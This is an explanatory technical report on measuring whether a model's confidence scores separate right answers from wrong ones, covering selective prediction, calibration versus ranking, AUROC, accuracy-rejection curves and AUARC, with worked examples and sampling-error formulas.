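# AUROC and accuracy-rejection curves: measuring whether a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

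## Answers, confidence scores and the option to reject

AUROC and AUARC measure how well a confidence score separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. A confidence score is a number that comes with an answer and should be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. Some researchers use an uncertainty score instead, which reverses the order. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as a system rejects more and more of them, starting with the lowest-scored.

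Both measures assume a setup called selective prediction. A model answers every question, each answer gets a confidence score, and the system accepts only answers that score at or above a threshold. When it rejects an answer, the system may return nothing (abstention) or pass the question to a person or another system (deferral).

The threshold is usually separate from the model, so an operator can change it without retraining the model. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) compare it to a dial in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, where a tighter setting lowers the error rate but accepts fewer cases. Developers can also train a language model to decline questions by itself, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that this fixes the share of questions the model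 answers once training ends.

### Coverage, selective accuracy and selective risk

Suppose a model has answered $N$ questions. Answer $i$ has confidence score $s_i$, and $e_i$ is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. With the threshold at $\tau$, the system accepts the set $A$ of answers with $s_i \ge \tau$. Four quantities follow:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|A|}{N}, \qquad \text{rejection rate} = 1 - \frac{|A|}{N}$$

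$$\text{selective accuracy} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A}(1 - e_i), \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} e_i$$

Selective accuracy is the accuracy of the accepted answers, and selective risk is one minus that if every error counts the same. If the threshold rejects every answer, both are zero divided by zero, so their values have to be set by convention. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) sets selective accuracy to 0 in that case, while *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* (Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar, 2010) sets it to 100%.

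The values of $e_i$ come from a correctness function, which is the rule, program or judge model that labels an answer correct or incorrect. Labelling is trivial for multiple-choice questions, but free text requires deciding what counts as a match. For example, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, clean up both the answer and the reference answer, then by default accept the answer if the two strings are equal or either contains the other.

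Coverage and selective accuracy should be reported together, because it is easy to improve one by making the other worse. Zhang and colleagues compare a cautious model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with a bolder one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The cautious model gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% of all questions, against 8%) but also far fewer correct ones (4.95%, against 72%). Neither comparison shows which model has the better confidence score, since the bolder model might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

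Rejecting answers at random is a useful baseline for judging a confidence score. It reduces the number of wrong answers that reach the user, but on average it doesn't change selective accuracy. A confidence score is worth using only if rejecting the answers with the lowest scores raises selective accuracy.

### From character recognition to selective classification

The option to reject goes back to machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading characters blurred by worn type or device noise as a problem in statistical decision theory. The machine in the paper has one channel for each character and another for rejection. Chow worked out the best design under two criteria, the lowest expected loss, where each decision is weighted by its consequences, and the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate.

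In a later paper, from 1970, Chow examined the general relation between errors and rejections. As Nadeem and colleagues summarise it, the error rate falls steadily as the rejection rate rises, but Chow's rule gives the best possible trade-off only if it uses the exact probability of each class. Real systems have to estimate those probabilities, and the estimates can be far from correct.

The present vocabulary owes much to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They adopted the name "selective classification" and described a selective classifier as a pair $(f, g)$, where $f$ predicts a label and $g$ gives the probability of accepting that prediction. Coverage is then the average of $g$ over all inputs, and risk is the average loss on the accepted ones:

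$$\Phi = E[g(X)], \qquad R = \frac{E[\ell(f(X), Y)\, g(X)]}{\Phi}$$

The loss $\ell$ can be any number between 0 and 1, so a serious mistake can count more than a trivial one. If the loss is 1 for every error and 0 for every correct answer, and $g$ either accepts or rejects outright, risk and coverage reduce to the fractions above. El-Yaniv and Wiener called the tension between them the risk-coverage trade-off. They had a practical use in mind, in which a user sets a maximum error rate, such as 2%, and wants the largest coverage that meets it.

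El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the noise-free case, in which some classifier in the family under consideration is always right. To guarantee no errors with the largest possible coverage, the system should reject every input on which the classifiers that fit the training data disagree. This rule differs from putting a threshold on a confidence score, the method the rest of this report relies on, which they call a commonly used heuristic. People still use thresholds because the method takes little computation and works with any model that has a score, including models to which the noise-free theory does not apply.

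### Where a language model's score comes from

A language model has no single natural confidence score. The most direct score is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens (words and fragments of words) of its answer. Kim and Kang take the geometric mean of these probabilities so that the score does not depend on the answer's length. In a variant called P(True), the model is shown its answer and asked whether it is true. The score is then the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

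The model can also state its confidence in words, either as a percentage or with a label such as "fairly confident". This takes little extra computation and works through any interface that returns text. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), that makes it a common choice for agents built on closed commercial models.

Agreement among repeated samples doesn't require access to the model's internals either. The system asks the same question several times and uses the share of replies that match the answer in meaning as its confidence score. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) draw 16 replies per question, which takes a lot of computation, and they note that the method assumes that variation between replies reflects uncertainty about the answer.

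A trained probe is a small classifier that takes as input the model's hidden state, the vector of numbers at one layer of the network, and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a separate logistic regression, $\sigma(w^\top h + b)$, for each layer. Training these probes requires access to the hidden states and answers already known to be right or wrong.

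The choice of confidence score often depends on whether the model returns token probabilities. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that among the leading commercial families, only OpenAI's GPT models still do; Anthropic's Claude models never did, and Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Seven of the nine models in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) do not return them either.

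These scores depend on how the model is asked for its confidence. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing, with a penalty for wrong answers. The formats barely agreed, and the highest rank correlation between any two was 0.25. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet in more than a quarter of those cases the same model passed when given the option.

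Token probabilities have a similar problem. Kim and Kang kept each answer the same and changed only the text before it. The average score was 0.149 when they measured the probability after the question alone, and 0.732 when they measured it after the prompt that had produced the answer. The order of the answers also changed, and in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset this changed whether token probability or stated confidence ranked them better.

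The models in the Ghosh study have at most 7 billion parameters, so its findings on stated confidence may not apply to the best current systems. Hsiao's results suggest that they don't, at least for judging the quality of texts. On that task, stated confidence from recent GPT models is now a more robust signal than token probabilities when the prompt warns against overconfidence and asks for arguments on both sides.

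One confidence score can also beat another on one metric and lose to it on a different one. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares scores for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a hard science benchmark. Agreement among samples had a higher rank correlation with correctness than stated confidence did, 0.31 against 0.21. But stated confidence did better on selective risk averaged over all coverages, with 0.30 against 0.44. Fifty questions are far too few to say which score is better, but later examples show that this kind of reversal can occur without statistical noise.

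### Ranking is not calibration

A threshold uses only the order of the scores, because at any setting the system accepts the highest-scoring answers down to some point. Calibration concerns the values of the scores, which are calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, answers with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time, and so on.

A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for selecting answers. If a model is right on 70% of questions and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, its calibration error is exactly zero, as Matta and colleagues show. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same example with 0.6. With a constant score of 0.7, a threshold of 0.7 or lower accepts every answer and a higher one accepts none, so no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones.

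Confidence scores can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly even when they are poor estimates of probability. If a model gives every correct answer a confidence of 0.02 and every wrong answer 0.01, a threshold between the two values sorts the answers perfectly, even though the answers scored 0.02 are always correct.

Scores close to the constant score occur in practice. Ghosh and colleagues tested models on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.037, about half the 0.070 for agreement among samples. It also had about half the resolution, a measure of how far accuracy differs between answers with different confidence. Stated confidence was well calibrated because it stayed near the models' average accuracy. Choosing by calibration error alone would have selected the score that was worse at separating right answers from wrong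 ones.

Even when a model is well calibrated, rejecting its errors can mean rejecting many correct answers too. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and often has similar confidence in its right and wrong answers. Reducing the error rate to 5% required rejecting 52% of the correct answers.

Most recalibration does little to help with choosing which answers to accept, because the usual methods stretch or squeeze the scores without changing their order. Rabanser and Papernot argue that these methods therefore cannot do much to close the gap between a real score and a perfect ranking. The one practical exception occurs when scores are rounded. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, most token-based scores lay above 0.99, where rounding to four decimals turned many different values into ties. Spreading the scores out before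 rounding gave the operator usable thresholds again, but the same adjustment changed nothing when the scores were left unrounded.

Calibration still matters. Someone who reads "90%" next to an answer will take it as a probability, and a rule like Chow's, which weighs the penalty for an error against the penalty for a rejection, needs real probabilities. In *ECUASn*, Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) consider it a major flaw that the area under the risk-coverage curve does not measure calibration. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether anybody will use the scores as probabilities or only to sort the answers.

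### Ten answers and two scores

In this example, two confidence scores, A and B, rank the same ten answers from a model, seven correct and three wrong. The table lists the answers from most to least confident under each score, with ✓ for correct and ✗ for wrong.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
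| Score B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |

Without rejection, accuracy is 70% under either score, since the answers are the same. Score A places one wrong answer at the top of the list and the other two at the bottom. Under score B, the first four answers are correct, and the errors are in the middle and lower half of the list.

If the threshold for score B lies between positions 4 and 5, the system accepts four answers, all of them correct, so coverage is 40% and selective accuracy is 100%. If the threshold is lowered to between positions 8 and 9, the system accepts eight answers, five of them correct, so coverage is 80% and selective accuracy is 62.5%. That is worse than the model's 70% accuracy without rejection, because the two rejected answers are both correct.

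Real systems can fail in the same way. Herzog and colleagues had Android malware detectors reject a monthly quota of the apps with the lowest confidence scores. On the remaining apps, this lowered most of the detectors' F1 scores, which reflect both missed malware and false alarms.

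## The ROC curve and AUROC, step by step

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how well a score detects something as the threshold changes. Here, the score is the model's confidence, and it is used to detect correct answers. The curve plots the share of correct answers with confidence above the threshold (the true positive rate) against the share of wrong answers above it (the false positive rate). AUROC is the area under this curve. With a good confidence score, most of the correct answers are above the threshold before many wrong ones are, as the threshold is lowered.

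### Two measures called AUROC

ROC curves are more familiar as a way to judge classifiers than as a way to judge confidence. Take a spam filter that outputs the probability that a message is spam. Its AUROC as a classifier is the chance that a random spam message gets a higher probability than a random legitimate one. The AUROC of its confidence is the chance that a random correct decision gets higher confidence than a random mistake.

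A filter's AUROC as a classifier can be very different from the AUROC of its confidence. Suppose the filter outputs only 0.9 or 0.1 and classifies 90% of each kind of message correctly. Its AUROC as a classifier is 0.90. But it has the same 90% confidence in every decision, including the mistakes, so the AUROC of its confidence is 0.50, which is what random scores would get on average.

Psychologists use separate names for the two curves. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call the classifier's curve "type 1" and the confidence curve "type 2", and write AUROC2 for the area under the second. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, write AUROC$_f$, where f stands for failure. Papers on language models often write only "AUROC", and it can be hard to tell which curve they mean. For example,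 Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, describe the ROC curve as separating correct gradings from incorrect ones. But they convert every score into the model's confidence that the student's response is correct, so a model that is 95% sure a response is wrong gets a score of 0.05, even if its grading is right. Comparing those scores with the students' true marks would give the AUROC of a classifier.

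Some authors also treat errors as the positive class because they want to detect errors. This doesn't change the area as long as they also negate the score. If $S$ is the score of a correct answer and $E$ the score of an error, then $P(S > E) = P(-E > -S)$, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) note in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) uses an uncertainty score and defines AUROC as the probability that a correct answer has lower uncertainty than an incorrect one, which is the same number. Reversing the labels but not the score turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2.

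### Drawing the curve for score B

In the ten-answer example, score B ranked the answers ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ ✗ ✗ ✓ ✓. A threshold above the highest score accepts nothing, so the curve starts at (0, 0). Lowering the threshold then accepts one more answer at a time. Each of the seven correct answers moves the curve up by 1/7, and each of the three errors moves it right by 1/3.

| Answers accepted | Last answer let in | Share of wrong answers accepted | Share of correct answers accepted |
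|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | ✓ | 0 | 4/7 |
| 5 | ✗ | 1/3 | 4/7 |
| 6 | ✓ | 1/3 | 5/7 |
| 7 | ✗ | 2/3 | 5/7 |
| 8 | ✗ | 1 | 5/7 |
| 9 | ✓ | 1 | 6/7 |
| 10 | ✓ | 1 | 1 |

The result is a staircase. Under it are three columns, each 1/3 wide, with heights of 4/7, 5/7 and 5/7, so the area is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{4}{7} + \frac{5}{7} + \frac{5}{7}\right) = \frac{14}{21} \approx 0.667$$

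The curve for an oracle ranking goes straight up to (0, 1) and then right, so the area under it is 1. A score unrelated to correctness gives a curve near the diagonal, with an area of about 0.5.

### Why the area counts pairs

Counting pairs gives the same number. Seven correct answers and three errors make 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Four correct answers rank above the first error, five above the second and five above the third, so the correct answer ranks higher in 14 of the 21 pairs, or about 0.67.

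A grid shows why the two methods agree. It divides the square around the curve into one row for each correct answer and one column for each error, both in order of rank, so each of its 21 cells is one pair. When the curve crosses an error's column, its height is the number of correct answers already accepted, which are the ones ranked above that error. The cells under the curve are therefore exactly the pairs in the right order.

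In general, with $n_c$ correct answers, $n_w$ wrong ones and scores $s$,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_c\, n_w} \sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j] \right)$$

The double sum is the Mann-Whitney $U$ statistic, which statisticians use to test whether values in one group tend to be larger than values in another. A quicker way to compute it than comparing every pair is to rank all the answers from the lowest score (rank 1) to the highest, add up the ranks of the correct answers, and subtract $n_c(n_c+1)/2$. For score B, the correct answers have ranks 1, 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10, which add up to 42, so $U = 42 - 28 = 14$.

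The formula counts a tie as half a pair. Suppose score B is rounded so that the error in position 5 and the correct answer in position 6 have the same score. No threshold can accept one without the other, so the curve goes directly from (0, 4/7) to (1/3, 5/7). The straight line between those points cuts the cell for that pair in half. The AUROC rises from 14/21 to 14.5/21, or 0.690, because a misordered pair has become a tie. Similarly, if five correct answers and two errors share a score, the line cuts a block of ten cells in half. If every answer has the same score, the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

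Correct and wrong answers can have different score distributions even when the AUROC is 0.5. Grendár (2025) points out in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* that the test detects only an AUROC different from 0.5, although its traditional null hypothesis is that the two distributions are identical. For example, the ranking ✗ ✓ ✓ ✗ has two of its four pairs in the right order, so its AUROC is 0.5, but rejecting the last answer raises accuracy from 50% to 67%.

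### What AUROC ignores

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving them all, squaring them (if none are negative) or taking their logarithms (if all are positive) leaves it unchanged. The usual recalibration methods also leave it unchanged, unless they create or remove ties.

A model can be very overconfident and still have a respectable AUROC. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. After an audit, 87 remained. The model's average stated probability was 0.617, but it settled only nine, or 10.3%. The AUROC was 0.714. Dividing every probability by six would bring the average into line with the results but leave the AUROC at 0.714, because the ranking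 wouldn't change. That ranking was somewhat useful for deciding where to spend effort, since the model settled 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70.

AUROC also doesn't depend on the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose we replace each correct answer in the example with ten correct answers that have nearly the same score, so that they keep the same position relative to the errors. Accuracy rises from 70% to 96%, but the AUROC is still 0.667, because 140 of the 210 pairs are in the right order. AUROC therefore measures only the ranking. Traub and colleagues consider this a drawback for judging a whole system, because a system can also avoid errors by having a better model. AUROCs from different models aren't necessarily directly comparable either, since a more accurate model makes different errors, which may be easier or harder to detect.

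Nor does it matter to AUROC where in the ranking a mistake occurs. Score A ranked the same ten answers ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✗. The error at the top ranks above all seven correct answers, and the two at the bottom rank below all of them, so again 14 of 21 pairs are in the right order. The two scores have the same AUROC, but they would behave very differently in use:

| | AUROC | Selective accuracy at 40% coverage | Selective accuracy at 80% coverage |
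|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.667 | 75% | 87.5% |
| Score B | 0.667 | 100% | 62.5% |

Swapping an error with a neighbouring correct answer changes the AUROC by 1/21, wherever the swap happens in the list. But AUARC gives more weight to errors near the top.

### Sampling error

An AUROC from a test set is an estimate, and its precision depends mostly on the size of the rarer class. For a very accurate model, that means the number of errors. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for its standard error. They were writing for radiologists, whose positive class was diseased patients. With errors as the positive class and $\theta$ as the AUROC, it becomes

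$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (n_w - 1)(Q_1 - \theta^2) + (n_c - 1)(Q_2 - \theta^2)}{n_w\, n_c}}$$

Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two random errors both have lower confidence than one random correct answer, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random error has lower confidence than two random correct answers. We can estimate both from the scores. For planning a test before any scores exist, Hanley and McNeil suggest the approximations $Q_1 = \theta/(2-\theta)$ and $Q_2 = 2\theta^2/(1+\theta)$, which assume that the scores in each class follow an exponential distribution.

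Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 50 wrong, and has an AUROC of 0.80. Then $Q_1$ is 0.667, $Q_2$ is 0.711 and $\theta^2$ is 0.64, so

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 + 49 \times 0.0267 + 949 \times 0.0711}{50 \times 950}} = \sqrt{\frac{68.95}{47{,}500}} \approx 0.038$$

Even with 1,000 questions, the 95% interval is about 0.73 to 0.87, which is too wide to tell a mediocre score from a good one.

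Almost all of the numerator comes from its last term, where the 949 nearly cancels with the 950 in the denominator, leaving roughly 0.0711 divided by the 50 errors. Adding correct answers therefore barely reduces the standard error. With 9,950 correct answers and the same 50 errors, it is still 0.038. With 200 errors among 1,000 answers, it falls to 0.020. If errors are rare, a standard error of 0.02 requires about 180 of them. A model that is wrong 5% of the time would need about 3,600 questions to produce that many, and one that is wrong 1% of the time would need about 18,000.

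The standard error from these approximations depends on which class is treated as positive. Choosing correct answers gives 0.025 instead of 0.038, although the AUROC is the same. This happens because the exponential assumption makes the positive class's scores more spread out, so swapping the classes changes the assumed distributions. Estimating $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ from the actual scores avoids this problem, as does bootstrapping, which recomputes the AUROC on many random resamples of the answers. If only the AUROC and the two counts are available, the larger standard error is safer to use.

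For the mathematical conjectures, the nine successes are the rarer class. The approximate standard error is 0.10 with successes as the positive class and 0.08 with failures as the positive class, so the AUROC of 0.714 is only weak evidence that the ranking beats chance. The formula also assumes that the problems are independent, and these were not fully independent because some had similar proofs.

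Comparing two scores takes even more data if each has its own test set. Hanley and McNeil calculate that each score needs 176 cases of each class for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90. But researchers usually compare two confidence scores on the same answers. A question that is unusually hard to judge then tends to affect both scores, so a paired analysis can detect smaller differences. Checking whether two separate confidence intervals overlap loses this advantage because it ignores the pairing.

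### From radiology to language models

The theory of ROC curves developed in research on how people detect faint signals. Hanley and McNeil trace the pair interpretation to experiments in which an observer says which of two stimuli contains the signal, and they credit Bamber for the link with the Mann-Whitney statistic. In their example, a radiologist rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal", and the ratings had an AUROC of 0.893. This is a type 1 use because the AUROC measures how well the ratings detect disease. Psychologists also drew type 2 curves from people's ratings of confidence in their own answers, treating each point on the rating scale as a threshold.

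Hendrycks and Gimpel helped bring the type 2 use into deep learning. They used a neural network's highest class probability as its confidence, and measured how well this separated right predictions from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.97 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 0.93 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the network's average confidence in its *wrong* predictions was 86%, so the individual probabilities were misleading but still ranked the predictions well. The paper offers a rough scale for AUROC, on which 0.9 and above is excellent, 0.8 to 0.9 good, 0.7 to 0.8 fair, and anything lower poor or a failure. Hendrycks and Gimpel called the scale "debatable" and "imprecise", and the right standard depends on how serious an error would be.

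AUROC became a standard measure for language models partly through work on semantic entropy. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) addresses the problem that a model can spread its probability over several wordings of one answer. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, is 0.94 over the three wordings but 0.33 over the two meanings. The method samples several answers, groups those that imply each other, and uses the entropy over the groups as an uncertainty score.

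A follow-up appeared in *Nature* in 2024. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), the Oxford research group OATML's own account of that paper, lists AUROC and the area under the rejection accuracy curve (another name for AUARC) as the two main metrics. Averaged over five datasets and six models, the AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for ordinary entropy, according to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Hallucination Detector*. Semantic entropy can't catch an error that the model repeats consistently, because all the samples then agree.

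AUROC varies widely among recent models. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 on up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. The AUROC ranged from 0.498 (about chance) for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.565. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the same model scored 0.55 with numerical stated confidence and 0.62 with calibrated token probabilities on the short factual questions of SimpleQA.

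When Cacioli split the questions into six subject areas, a typical combination of model and subject had only 20 errors, too few to estimate AUROC precisely. The median 95% interval was 0.20 wide, and GLM-5's AUROC of 0.818 in the humanities was based on only three errors. Data processing can affect AUROC even more than sampling does. In the first version of the study, GPT-oss-120B appeared to have an AUROC of 0.530, but the software had failed to find a confidence score for 980 of its 1,500 answers and had filled in 50 instead. Without those answers, the AUROC was 0.800.

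*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports higher AUROCs, from 0.784 to 0.901 for six models, using the probability each model gave its chosen option. With about 1,273 answers per model, the 95% intervals were 0.04 to 0.06 wide. Kev 4B had the lowest AUROC and was wrong on 3.0% of the answers to which it gave a probability of at least 90%. Solar Decide had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.811, but was wrong on 10.8% of such answers. The 90% threshold accepted 199 answers from Kev 4B and 1,017 from Solar Decide, but AUROC does not measure this difference in the scale of their probabilities.

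The highest values often come from small tests of accurate models. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for a DeepSeek model on 99 trivia questions. The model got 90 right, so the estimate is based on only nine errors. Hanley and McNeil's approximation gives a standard error of about 0.05, and the usual symmetric 95% interval would extend past 1, the highest possible value. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), one model answered all 108 questions correctly. Its AUROC was undefined because there were no errors to pair with its correct answers.

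## The accuracy-rejection curve and AUARC, step by step

An accuracy-rejection curve plots selective accuracy against the rejection rate. AUARC is the area under this curve, which equals the curve's average height because the rejection rate runs from 0 to 1.

### Curves for comparing cancer classifiers

Nadeem and colleagues presented the curve at a 2009 workshop on machine learning in systems biology. They worked with microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample and can help distinguish types of tumour. Earlier studies had compared classifiers by making them classify every sample. In medicine, no prediction is often better than an unreliable one, so Nadeem and colleagues asked whether the best classifier without rejection is still the best when classifiers can decline to classify some samples.

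Each of their curves starts at $(0, a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy with nothing rejected, and ends at $(1, 1)$, because they set accuracy to 100% when the classifier rejects everything. They calculated accuracy at 500 rejection rates for five standard classifiers, and the most accurate classifier sometimes changed with the rejection rate. In one experiment, a support vector machine had an accuracy of about 87% without rejection, against 85% for a random forest, but the random forest was more accurate once both rejected half of the samples.

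Nadeem and colleagues describe three patterns: two curves may cross, start together and diverge as the rejection rate rises, or stay evenly spaced. In 90 experiments on synthetic data, they counted 43 cases of crossing, 64 of diverging and 22 of even spacing. The counts add up to more than 90 because an experiment with five classifiers can show several patterns. Two experiments had no results. They concluded that comparing classifiers without rejection is not equivalent to comparing them with rejection.

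That conclusion is weaker for the more realistic experiments. Eighteen of the 90 used synthetic data modelled on real patients. Of the 16 with results, 10 showed even spacing and only 3 showed crossing. The curves for real patients did cross often, including five times in a colon cancer dataset, but that dataset had only 62 people. The counts are also rough, because the paper defines the patterns in words and gives no numerical test for when two curves "almost" overlap.

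Nadeem and colleagues compared classifiers by looking at their accuracy-rejection curves. They mentioned the area under these curves only as future work, suggesting it might be as useful as the area under the ROC curve. If two accuracy-rejection curves cross, the area can't show which classifier is better at a particular rejection rate.

AUARC later became a common measure for language models. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024) used it to evaluate confidence scores for models that return only text. They found that a simple measure of how widely a model's answers to one question differ in meaning can reliably predict the quality of those answers. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) explains AUARC alongside AUROC.

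Nadeem and colleagues compared classifiers with different accuracies, so their curves could start at different heights. Researchers who study language models now often compare several confidence scores for the same answers. These curves all start at the same point, so any difference in AUARC comes from how the scores rank the answers.

### Calculating AUARC for score B

In the ten-answer example, score B ranked the answers ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ ✗ ✗ ✓ ✓. To calculate its AUARC, we accept the top answer, then the top two, and so on, and write down the selective accuracy each time.

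| Answers accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last answer let in | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Selective accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0.714 | 0.625 | 0.667 | 0.700 |

AUARC is the mean of the bottom row, which is 0.834. In general, if $A_k$ is the accuracy of the $k$ most confident answers out of $n$,

$$\text{AUARC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} A_k$$

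Many papers instead report the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. It averages the selective risks $1 - A_k$, so for score B it is 0.166.

Other ways of calculating the area give slightly different numbers. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins neighbouring points with straight lines, starts at a coverage of $1/n$ and divides the area by the width of the coverage range. This method would give score B an AUARC of 0.832. Extending the line to the fixed end point, where accuracy is 1 and the system accepts nothing, would give 0.849. With thousands of answers and no ties, these differences nearly disappear, but with ties they can be large.

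The Pap smear study also shows why it can be a mistake to pool scores from several models. It trained and tested on five splits of the data and recalibrated the confidence scores separately for each, so a score of 0.9 from one split might not mean the same as 0.9 from another. Pooling the predictions into one ranking can give a noticeably different area from averaging the areas of the five splits.

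Some researchers measure the area under only part of the curve because they don't expect to use very high or very low coverage. A truncated area isn't comparable with a full one. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), which reproduces an earlier study, calculates AURC both over the full curve and only up to 73.7% coverage. The gap between confidence signals was smaller on the truncated curve but didn't reverse.

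### Random and oracle rankings

An AUARC of 0.834 means little without knowing what a useless score and a perfect one would get on the same answers.

Rejecting answers at random leaves selective accuracy unchanged on average, so the expected AUARC of a random ranking is the model's plain accuracy, 0.70. A single random ranking can land above or below that by luck. For ten answers with three errors, the standard deviation of AUARC across random rankings is 0.13, so score B is only about one standard deviation above the random average. With 1,000 answers and the same accuracy, the standard deviation would be about 0.014, and an AUARC of 0.834 would be overwhelming evidence that the score is better than random.

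An oracle ranking puts the seven correct answers first. Selective accuracy is then 1 for the first seven steps, followed by 7/8, 7/9 and 7/10, giving a mean (the AUARC) of 0.935. The AUARC is below 1 even for this ranking because the system has to accept some errors at low rejection rates. The worst possible ranking puts the three errors first and has an AUARC of 0.371.

For a large sample, the oracle's area has a simple formula. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy and $c$ the coverage. As long as $c$ is at most $a$, the system accepts only correct answers and selective accuracy is 1. Beyond that point, it has already accepted every correct answer, so selective accuracy is $a/c$. Averaging over all coverages gives

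$$\int_0^a 1\,dc + \int_a^1 \frac{a}{c}\,dc = a - a\ln a = a(1 - \ln a)$$

With $a = 0.7$, the formula gives 0.950. The ten-answer oracle gets 0.935 because it averages over only ten steps, and the difference shrinks as the sample grows. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv derived the same result in terms of risk in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018). If $r$ is the error rate, the oracle's AURC is about $r + (1 - r)\ln(1 - r)$, which is one minus the formula above. In their example, the exact sum was 0.04802 and the approximation was 0.04800.

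The formula is useful for checking published numbers. The study reproduced in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* reported an oracle AURC of 0.068 for 300 problems at 63.0% accuracy. The formula gives 0.079 for the full curve, and stopping the curve at 73.7% coverage would give about 0.01. Neither matches the reported value, so it isn't clear what area the study calculated.

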